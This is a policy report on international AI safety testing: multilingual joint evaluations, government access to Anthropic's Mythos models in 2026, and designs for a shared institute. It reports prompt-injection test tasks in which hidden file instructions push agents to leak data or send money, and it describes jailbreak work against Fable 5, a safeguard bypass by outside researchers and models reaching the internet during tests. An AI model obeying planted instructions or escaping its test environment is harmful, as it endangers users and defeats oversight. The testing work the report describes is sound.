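Most of the judge's mistakes in Japanese were also of the dangerous kind, passing answers that human reviewers found unacceptable. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, and the judge had passed 40 of them. An institute relying on the judge alone would have reported a failure rate of about 10% instead of the true rate of about 20%. For the other model, the judge passed 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, so it would still be useful for finding some failures quickly.

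The judge most often misjudged answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. A human reader notices that the harmful information negates the warning.

Human reviewers were inconsistent too. For one prompt, the English and French answers explained in similar terms how someone might disable copyright protection. The French reviewer thought there was enough detail to act on, but the English reviewer did not. South Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed, and the same reviewer might change their mind on a second reading. Most languages had very few reviewers, who could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages came from real differences in what the model wrote.

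The cybersecurity part covered only one model, Mistral Large, but used more than 130,000 prompts. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Britain ran the model on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a benchmark that France had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated the tests. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand, which spared them much of the investigation that the pilot had required.

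France's contribution is the best public example of a member sharing material the others could not have downloaded. It suggests that members are willing to share private tests at least occasionally, even though the mission statement doesn't oblige them to.

### Testing agents without the United States

The network published its third exercise in July 2025, at a meeting in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom as participants. The United States is not listed, and the published accounts don't explain why. It hadn't left the network, since the testers used American software to run Cybench and the American centre hosted the other members in San Diego that December. The network ran its largest exercise without the country that is home to most of the leading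 developers, so it can evidently run a joint test without any one member when the models are easy to obtain.

Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages now included Hindi but no longer Cantonese or Malay. The testers gave simulated tools to two models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, and observed what the models did with them.

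Some of the tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. Still others were innocent but easy to carry out in a harmful way. For instance, a user might ask the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets might contain a password.

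The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, far below the 85% and 74% of the previous exercise. Agents are probably harder to make safe than chatbots, but the two exercises also used different models and tasks. A fail did not always mean that the agent had done harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request and, in some tasks, if it couldn't get its tools to work. In English, these tool problems affected about 30% of the innocent tasks.

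The smaller model scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on protecting sensitive information. The Canadian reviewers suspected that it was less able to follow the hidden malicious instructions in Farsi, rather than more careful, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe for Iranian or Afghan users.

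The automated judges were less reliable than before. The testers used two this time and kept their verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human reviewers. One judge disagreed with the humans in 23% of cases on average and the other in 28%. Both were too lenient in most languages but stricter than the human reviewers in Mandarin.

### What the settings changed

Britain led the cybersecurity part. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the AI Office ran the tests with Britain and Australia. The three members tried two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks, and normally allowed ten attempts at each task. They then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

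Most of the changes made little difference. Removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and neither did rewording its instructions. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The results became more certain over the first five attempts but hardly at all after that.

The savings a small institute could make by halving its attempts and keeping its budget low may apply only to tests of weak models. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might need a higher limit, as Claude Mythos Preview did nine months later.

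The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical problems appeared in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but the scores probably understate both models' capabilities.

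The published findings also contain an error. The detailed results show that Model E got worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F was hardly affected. The summary swaps the two models, and AISI's shorter account repeats the mistake. It does little harm, but nine participants missed it, so a government that relies on other people's tests needs at least one official who reads the detailed results.

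Australia took part in the joint testing a year before its institute opened. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) credits researchers from the national science agency, a university, the Gradient Institute and two other organisations. Evidently, a state without an institute can contribute to a joint test if it has a few good research groups, as long as someone in government coordinates them.

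No fourth exercise seems to have followed. The members have since spent their time turning what they learned into written guidance.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on eight general principles in February 2026, including that every evaluation needs a clear purpose and that evaluators should say how uncertain their results are. In July they met in Seoul and presented the network's longer guide, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* is mainly for independent evaluators who use existing tests and have software mark the answers.

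The guide follows an evaluation from start to finish. Evaluators first write down what they want to measure and why, then choose a benchmark that measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard. Next they work out how to get a fair performance from the model, which may mean trying several prompts. They should do this on part of the questions, usually 70% to 80%, and keep the rest for the final test. Otherwise they could choose prompts that happen to suit the test questions, and the score would be too high.

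The guide also addresses the problem that emerged in the pilot. Evaluators should always mark answers the same way, but they may use different prompts for different models to measure the best each can do. They should keep full logs and record the exact model version, the company that hosted it, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. If a model does the marking, people should check a representative sample of its verdicts.

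These rules make it easier for one state to rely on another's result. Suppose Singapore tests a new model and finds that it gives dangerous medical advice in Malay. If Canada knows only the score, it has to trust Singapore or repeat the whole test. With the logs and settings, a Canadian tester could read some of the answers and rerun perhaps 50 questions, which might take a few days. If the results agreed, Canada could act on the rest of Singapore's findings with some confidence.

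So far, though, this would work only for fairly simple tests. The guide doesn't cover AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or the design of new tests. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

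The guide also doesn't specify what a poor institute can safely skip, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. In a separate paper, France's INESIA advises evaluators to first identify what decision their work will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something. For a team of 13, this advice is more useful than a long list of things every evaluator ought to do.

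### Has the network ever shared early access or secrets?

There is no public sign that the network has ever arranged pre-release access for its members. Every model it has named in its joint tests was open-weight. The third exercise included an unnamed closed model, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the testers had access to it before its release.

UK AISI and US AISI have tested an unreleased model together, but as a pair rather than through the network. The two institutes, which had their own ties to Anthropic, had access to an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited time before its release in October 2024, and shared their findings with the company. They published the results in November, around the time of the network's pilot. In *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) treated the two tests together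 as the first real signs of collaboration, but the network's pilot was a very different kind of collaboration, which measured how well an old benchmark worked on a model that anyone could download.

Confidential findings are harder to be sure about because governments wouldn't announce them. The mission statement allows members to share domestic results, and some may well have done so privately. But the publicly known confidential exchanges are between particular governments, as in Australia's agreements with Britain and Canada. The closest publicly known example within the network is France's private benchmark, which was a test rather than a finding about a dangerous model.

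The size and mix of the membership probably explain much of this. A developer that gave the whole network an unreleased model would have to trust ten members to keep it secret. One of them is the EU, whose AI Office can fine the developer. Members may also hesitate to tell nine others about a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, because attackers could use it.

The network therefore pools methods and labour, but each member must arrange its own access. Pooling is still useful, especially to a state that can offer a language or a few good researchers in return for help with everything else. Some proposals would give the network tiers of membership or a permanent staff, which might make it easier to share sensitive material among fewer members. For now, even its published results are of limited use to a government deciding which models to avoid. Seah and colleagues label their models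 A to F without naming them, so a government can learn that AI agents leak private data, but not which ones are unsuitable for places such as hospitals.

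## Who received Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, and when

Members of the network have to arrange their own access to unreleased models, and in 2026 some governments were much better at this than others. Anthropic's Mythos models are the best case to study because many governments wanted access and Anthropic gave it to very few.

Anthropic released four versions of Mythos in 2026: Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. From June it also sold a model called Fable to the general public. At the launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with stronger safeguards. The table shows when AISI and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got the first three versions of Mythos.

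| Version | Announced | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Published results by 14 April | Received an offer at the end of May |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Was testing it by July | Was testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No access at release | No access at release |

### April and May: Britain gets in early

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A government without access could not judge for itself how dangerous the model was or use it to repair its own systems early.

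AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Shah reported that AISI had also tested a newer version by mid-May. The German government had no access at first. On 9 June, two months after the announcement, DPA reported only that the country's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was in contact with Anthropic.

The EU had been asking for access to Mythos since April, for a long time without success. Anthropic repeatedly cited the risk of misuse, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that a parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model in a letter from George Osborne,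 the former British chancellor who led its talks with the EU, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after meeting the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA was to join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that no EU agency had received Mythos before.

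On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It mostly chose organisations whose software was so widely used that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists Germany, France, Canada and Australia among these countries. A German company may therefore have been using Mythos while the BSI was still talking to Anthropic.

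### June and July: the American order

Before Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, American officials and AISI both tried to break Fable's safeguards. AISI had only a short time, but it made progress towards a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's other outside testers had not found one.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

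The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws. The order's wording covered AISI's staff like any other foreigners, although neither side was arguing about foreign testers.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The partners were American organisations. The government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The international partners in Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic also promised American agencies, but not other governments, more early access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power for their tests.

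The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back licensing if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). In late June, two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

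*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement disagreed.

AISI was nevertheless working with Mythos 5 by July. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) identifies Mythos 5 as the model behind the most serious accident in AISI's cyber tests that month.

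### September: ENISA gets one version and AISI misses the next

On 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The partners were all American and did not include AISI. Anthropic had never left the institute out before, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) and Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

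On 10 September, a day after these reports, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) noted that selected partners had received the model three months earlier. The American order had been in force for only 18 of the 104 days since the San Francisco meeting. For much of the remaining time, Anthropic and the EU were arguing about what kind of access ENISA should have, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. They agreed that the agency could use the model only for defence. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

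The reason for AISI's exclusion became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

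The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The official added that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That can't have been true before June, since AISI and American officials both tested Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. The claim fits the summer better, when the government was already restricting GPT-5.6.

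Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were also involved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had launched these models on 22 September, so AISI could have tested them by the time the request became public, but only as an ordinary customer.

A British official confirmed the request, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model.

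On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI their models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer stance on international safety work. The reason for the reversal is unclear.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the lapse at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the gap for Anthropic's strongest model was at least 40 days. OpenAI was sharing unreleased models with AISI again by 10 November, when the Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra began. That month Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which vetted cybersecurity and life science organisations can apply to use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

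### Four explanations of who gets access

A state's access to the Mythos models might depend on its technical skill, its legal power, how far the developer trusts it with a dangerous model, or whether the developer's home government consents. Each explanation fits some of what happened in 2026.

Technical skill helps to explain Britain's early access. AISI had been running the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models. Its work on Fable 5's safeguards in June was also useful to Anthropic, which wants testers to find jailbreaks before criminals do. But AISI was no less skilled in September, when it did not receive Mythos 5.1. Most Glasswing partners needed no record of testing AI models, because Anthropic chose them for the software they had to protect. Skill seems to matter much more when a state wants to evaluate a model than when it wants to use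 one for its own defence.

It is unclear how much the EU's legal power helped it get Mythos 5. ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the AI Office gained the right to demand access, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before that right took effect, and Britain got Mythos first without any such right. Anthropic knew in May that the power was coming, which may have sped up the talks, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

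Even a clear legal right might not have given the Commission access to Mythos 5.1. The AI Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market, and Anthropic offered this one only to American organisations. The Commission could argue that Fable 5.1, which is generally available, is probably the same model underneath. But if another order like June's were in force, Anthropic would have to break American law to satisfy a European demand, and I doubt it would.

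Trust and security explain much of ENISA's wait. In June the EU still had to set up safeguards before ENISA could use the model, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who called agreeing on secure access the priority. Anthropic also set security requirements for its new Glasswing partners, which was reasonable because anyone who broke into a careless partner's account could have used Mythos to attack others. The Commission and ENISA are now planning a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it won't be ready until the end of 2026.

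Security is a weaker explanation for what happened to AISI. The July accident gave American officials a plausible reason to worry about British testing, but the official who spoke to Politico didn't mention it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also had accidents. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during badly configured tests.

The changes from June onwards mostly came from Washington. AISI lost its access and regained it within weeks, though its skills and legal powers stayed the same. In September a White House request was enough without an order, probably because both companies remembered what had happened to Fable 5 in June.

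American consent doesn't fully explain who received Mythos and when. Anthropic chose Britain over Germany in April, two months before the export order. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September but had to wait months for Mythos, although both developers answer to the same government. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which never put Mythos on general sale and had more reason to be careful. Still, it suggests that a developer has a lot of discretion over models that Washington is willing to share.

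I think the home government's consent is the most important of the four, because it can override the others. Within the limits Washington sets, a developer picks testers it trusts and finds useful. Legal power improves a state's bargaining position, but it did not get the EU the one version of Mythos that Anthropic was reserving for Americans. A smaller state that wants early access can and should pay for skilled testers and a secure laboratory, but it could still lose that access through a decision in which it has no say.

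### Would a joint request have worked better?

ENISA is the nearest thing to a test of whether states can get access by asking as a group, since it serves 27 states and a market that no American developer would want to lose. Asking together was evidently not enough, because ENISA was still waiting for access five months after the Mythos announcement, while Britain, acting alone, had published test results within a week.

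However, the EU started with no secure way to use the model, so the comparison doesn't show that joint requests are generally slower. A group with a secure laboratory and experienced testers would have avoided much of the argument over terms. Anthropic is also willing to work with bodies that answer to many governments, since Techzine lists NATO and ENISA among the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing.

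A joint request would probably have had less effect on the White House. Its stated worry was that foreign partners would see new models before American systems were secure, and sharing them with ten governments instead of one would have added to that worry. The reported reversal also applied only to Britain, and came less than three weeks after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York. It is unclear whether they discussed AISI, but Britain had a close relationship to draw on, and Washington might have been less accommodating if it had to do the same for everyone else.

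But several states together could offer more in return, such as a larger market and testers who speak more languages. They could also ask for less than equal access, such as a limit on how long an American review may delay everyone else's. Britain and the EU would both have benefited from such a limit in September. They don't seem to have asked for one together, so nobody knows how the US government would have responded.

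I suspect a joint request would have helped Germany and other latecomers get access from Anthropic in the spring, but would have had little effect on the White House in the autumn. A joint request also carries a risk that separate requests avoid. When ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, neither did any member state relying on it.

### Models that need nobody's permission

None of this applies to an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights. Testers don't need to be on a partner list or pass a company's security checks, and nobody can take the model back. Moonshot can't switch off a copy of Kimi K3 on a computer in Canberra, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide on 12 June because it controlled access to the model.

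The American review doesn't cover these models. In August White House officials told the leading companies that the review would include only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models face the review, with Meta and Nvidia. The White House has even less influence over the leading Chinese developers, because it can't ask Moonshot or DeepSeek for the kind of favour it asked of Anthropic.

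The June order was less effective than it looked. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the attack code that had worried the government, every model it tested could write the code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. For that task at least, the order withheld an ability that foreigners could get from Moonshot.

The exception applies only once a model's weights are public. Until then, testers depend on the developer, as they did with Kimi K3. A company that publishes one model's weights may keep its next model closed.

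Open models also lag some months behind closed ones, so a state that tested only open models would have learned about Mythos-level hacking late. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If one of them publishes its model's weights, every government can test the model that day, but criminals can download it then too.

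## Proposals for an institute shared by middle powers

Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have real economic or diplomatic weight. No group of them has founded a joint evaluation institute, and nobody seems to have published a complete plan for one. A complete plan would have to specify what the members share, who pays, who decides and how the institute obtains models to test, but most proposals specify only what to share.

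### Calls for cooperation

The boldest idea is that middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, could create an influential new authority over AI companies, separate from both superpowers. Speakers suggested this in Ottawa on 16 June 2026, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, four days after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. People from AI policy organisations were meeting at the British High Commission to discuss the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio oversees.

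An authority would need legal powers as well as testers. Each member would probably have to pass a law like the EU's AI Act and let a joint body enforce it, and no government seems to have offered to do this. Canada may not want to lead such a body either. That same week its prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

Britain made a more modest offer in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), a speech Liz Kendall gave in April as technology secretary. She wanted Britain to work more closely with other middle powers on AI security and to share AISI's experience of testing models. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) names France, Germany and Canada as partners. Kendall's main promise was a guide to good testing practice, which the international network published in July.

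Under this arrangement, other states learn methods from AISI quickly and without a treaty, but they have no say in what it tests and no right to use the models it has access to. Kendall mentioned a closer partnership, the Quantum Development Group, in which 13 countries work together on quantum technology. But she offered it as a template for investing jointly in AI, not for testing it.

*What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, recommends that Britain and its allies pool resources for cloud systems that work across NATO and open-source projects that no single ally could fund alone. It does not propose pooling AISI, which it treats as a national strength that gives Britain standing abroad. A British government that agreed would hesitate to merge AISI into a joint institute. In the autumn, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination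 on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help other middle powers cooperate. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) then proposed that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards backed by the United States and China, both of which a middle-power institute would exclude.

Norway and Finland have gathered the widest support. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) when it was published on 21 September. The signatories want countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", and they ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Because the institution would be open to the United States and China, agreeing on its powers would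 be harder than among allies. The call does not specify whether the institution would test models itself.

According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. If the companies keep this promise, small states should hear about dangers sooner, but they might still rely on the companies' own tests.

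The most concrete of these calls is *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three guest authors for the British defence think tank RUSI. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada that could later admit allies in Europe and Asia. The two governments would buy AI systems together, set common standards and combine AISI's testers with their Canadian counterparts to check whether products meet those standards. They would also exchange staff, with a special visa to make this easier, and build shared test sites for military AI.

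Joint purchasing could give the institute access to models. If both governments bought AI for their hospitals only from companies that had passed the joint test, a company that wanted the contracts would have to cooperate. This would work well for finished products but less well for unreleased models, because a developer has little reason to hand over its next model in order to sell the current one.

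### Three partial designs

The most detailed design is also the oldest. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, just before the network's first meeting. They propose three tiers of membership:

- Core members have an established institute and good cybersecurity. They vote, lead working groups and can use everything the network shares.
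- Associate members are states whose work on AI safety is just beginning. They join working groups and get some of the shared resources, but do not vote.
- Observers, such as universities, companies or other governments, contribute to particular projects.

A small secretariat would run the network. The countries with the most developed institutes, then Britain and the United States, would hold permanent positions in it, and one to three other core members would rotate through the remaining positions. Members would pay voluntarily at first, and later perhaps by a formula based on the size of their economies.

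Adan and colleagues advise against asking developers to give the whole network early access to models, because companies want to choose whom they trust, some members have weaker security, and the network can't put pressure on anyone. They also expected the American and British institutes to be reluctant to extend their arrangements to the other members. They propose instead that members with access share some of their results. However, a company may show an institute less if it knows that the findings will be shared.

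Events in 2026 mostly support the advice on access, but the proposed secretariat now looks like a mistake. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI for a time, so one of the two proposed permanent members was working against the other. A middle-power version could keep the tiers and give the permanent positions to, for example, Britain and the EU.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford, sorts the tasks of AISI and the AI Office by how closely the two bodies should cooperate on them. They could jointly test models that are already on sale and recognise each other's results. They would also agree on who evaluates which systems, and share tools. Each would work alone whenever a test needed confidential information or special access to a model.

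Mutual recognition would probably save the most work. If the AI Office could rely on AISI's hacking tests, its roughly 40 safety staff could do other work. But the Office has to defend its decisions in court, and a judge may want to know why it relied on a foreign body that the developer was free to refuse. Thurnherr and colleagues also propose that both bodies interpret the same results separately where the method is uncertain.

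In both papers, early access depends on national agreements, so a state without one would benefit only from whatever results its partners pass on.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others jointly build AI for factories, power grids and other critical systems. This would be a far larger project than an evaluation institute, costing several hundred billion dollars over several years. The paper mentions testing only once, in a list of things to pool, but its rules for running the coalition would also suit an institute. Countries would get access in return for contributing money, technology, energy, data or purchasing commitments. Large allocations would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or block a decision. Professionals would make the technical decisions, and members could still run national projects.

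Brookings draws a useful lesson from Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus was a company with a balance sheet and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, which was meant to produce a European cloud, was a standards association with little capital, and no single party had to deliver a product. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. The international network of institutes looks more like Gaia-X. A shared institute would do better with a director who had to deliver something definite, such as a report on every leading model within three weeks of its release.

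The table compares the proposals on the four points.

| Proposal | What members would share | Who would pay | Who would decide | How it would obtain models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa discussion (BetaKit) | Authority over AI companies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| British-led cooperation (Kendall) | Testing methods and experience | No common budget | Each state | AISI's own agreements |
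| Nordic call (President of the Republic of Finland) | Standards, incident reports, expertise | Not stated | Not stated | Developers give qualified evaluators access |
| UK–Canada partnership (RUSI) | Purchasing, standards, testing, staff | Joint fund for defence AI, otherwise not stated | The two governments | Not stated |
| Tiered network (Adan and colleagues) | Methods, standards, some results | Voluntary payments, later a formula | Core members vote | Each institute's own agreements |
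| AISI and AI Office (Thurnherr and colleagues) | Tests of released models, tools, results | No common budget | Each body | Released versions for joint tests |
| Industrial coalition (Brookings) | Computing, research, data, testing | Members, in return for access | Supermajority | Not stated |

More detailed plans may come from projects funded by the Astralis Foundation. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how middle powers can make AI safer, and listed independent evaluation as one role they could play. Applications closed on 23 October.

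*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) proposes a network of many evaluators using comparable methods instead of a single institution. Its precedent is the response to the Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. The response team founded afterwards did not become a world authority on computer security. Other countries and companies set up their own teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them. Under the proposal, AI evaluators would earn accreditation by showing that they can handle frontier systems securely, and would then get controlled access to models.

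This is a good argument against a distant body that does all the testing, since a researcher in Nairobi may notice problems that one in London would miss. But FIRST's members were defending networks they could already examine, whereas AI evaluators need developers to give them access, and accreditation doesn't oblige developers to do so. Accreditation could still make access easier, because a developer could check one certificate instead of the security of 20 laboratories.

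### The European Medicines Agency: national assessors and a single opinion

Two existing European bodies solve parts of this problem. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), national agencies do most of the scientific work, but the result applies in all member states.

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the EU sends its trial data to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A committee chooses two of its members, from different countries, to lead the assessment with experts from their national agencies. The other members comment and question the company, and the committee adopts an opinion. The European Commission turns this into a decision binding in every member state. Malta therefore benefits from an assessment that, say, Swedish and Dutch experts carried out.

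All 27 EU states are members of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also take part. Companies' fees cover roughly nine-tenths of the budget, and most of the rest comes from the EU. EMA passes some of the fees on to the national agencies that do the work. Each EU state nominates one member of the committee, which tries to reach a consensus and otherwise decides by majority. Members who disagree can put their reasons on record.

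An AI version would suit the existing institutes. AISI and a German team might lead on hacking, and Singapore and Canada on languages. Payment for each assessment would also give a small institute a reason to stay good at its speciality.

The comparison with the EMA fails mainly on access. A drug company can't sell its product until it has approval, so it brings the evidence and pays the fee. An AI developer can release a model in Europe without waiting for outside approval, so a shared institute without legal power would have to ask for the model and find its own funding. EMA's assessors also mostly judge trials that the company has already run, while AI testers do many of the experiments themselves.

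Medicines also change more slowly than models. A standard EMA assessment can take up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. If EMA had begun assessing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and taken the full 210 days without pauses, it would have finished on 3 November. Anthropic had released two newer versions by then.

The European Medicines Agency can move faster in an emergency. In 2020 it examined data on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine as they arrived, and recommended the vaccine on 21 December, 20 days after the formal application. Britain's regulator, acting alone, had authorised it on 2 December. A shared AI institute could similarly start evaluating early versions of a model, but only if the developer supplied them.

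### The European weather centre: a shared machine

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) pools the expensive equipment and leaves the local work to its members. Its scientists run a global forecast on a supercomputer several times a day. National weather services use the results to make more detailed forecasts and warn their citizens. Members can also use part of the supercomputer for their own research.

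The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was established by its own treaty and is not an EU body. About 35 states take part, roughly two-thirds as full members and the rest under cooperation agreements. The full members include non-EU states such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Britain stayed a member after Brexit because membership does not depend on the EU, whereas the European Medicines Agency, an EU agency, had to move from London to Amsterdam. A separate treaty is the better model for a group that might include Britain, Canada and Japan.

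Full members of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts contribute in proportion to their national income. If a shared evaluation institute with AISI's budget of £66 million used this rule, a country with 5% of the members' combined income would pay £3.3 million a year. The centre also earns money from other work, such as running climate and atmosphere services for the EU.

Each full member has one vote on the governing council, but the voting rules depend on the subject. The yearly budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members, and those supporters must together pay at least two-thirds of the contributions. This prevents small states from voting for a bigger centre at the expense of the large ones, and a few large states from imposing a budget on everyone else. But two members who together pay more than a third of the contributions can block a budget that all the others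 want.

The weather centre's great advantage is that nobody owns the atmosphere, so no company can withdraw access to it. Weather services have also exchanged observations for generations. Open-weight models come closest to this, since a shared institute could run them for every member on a common supercomputer. For closed models, the main constraint is the developer's permission, which members can't get by sharing a supercomputer.

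Weather forecasts also carry less risk than predictions about AI models. A national weather service can check within days whether ECMWF was right, and a leaked forecast hurts almost no one. A prediction that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may be impossible to check safely, and its details could help an attacker. An AI centre would need secrecy rules that ECMWF has mostly done without.

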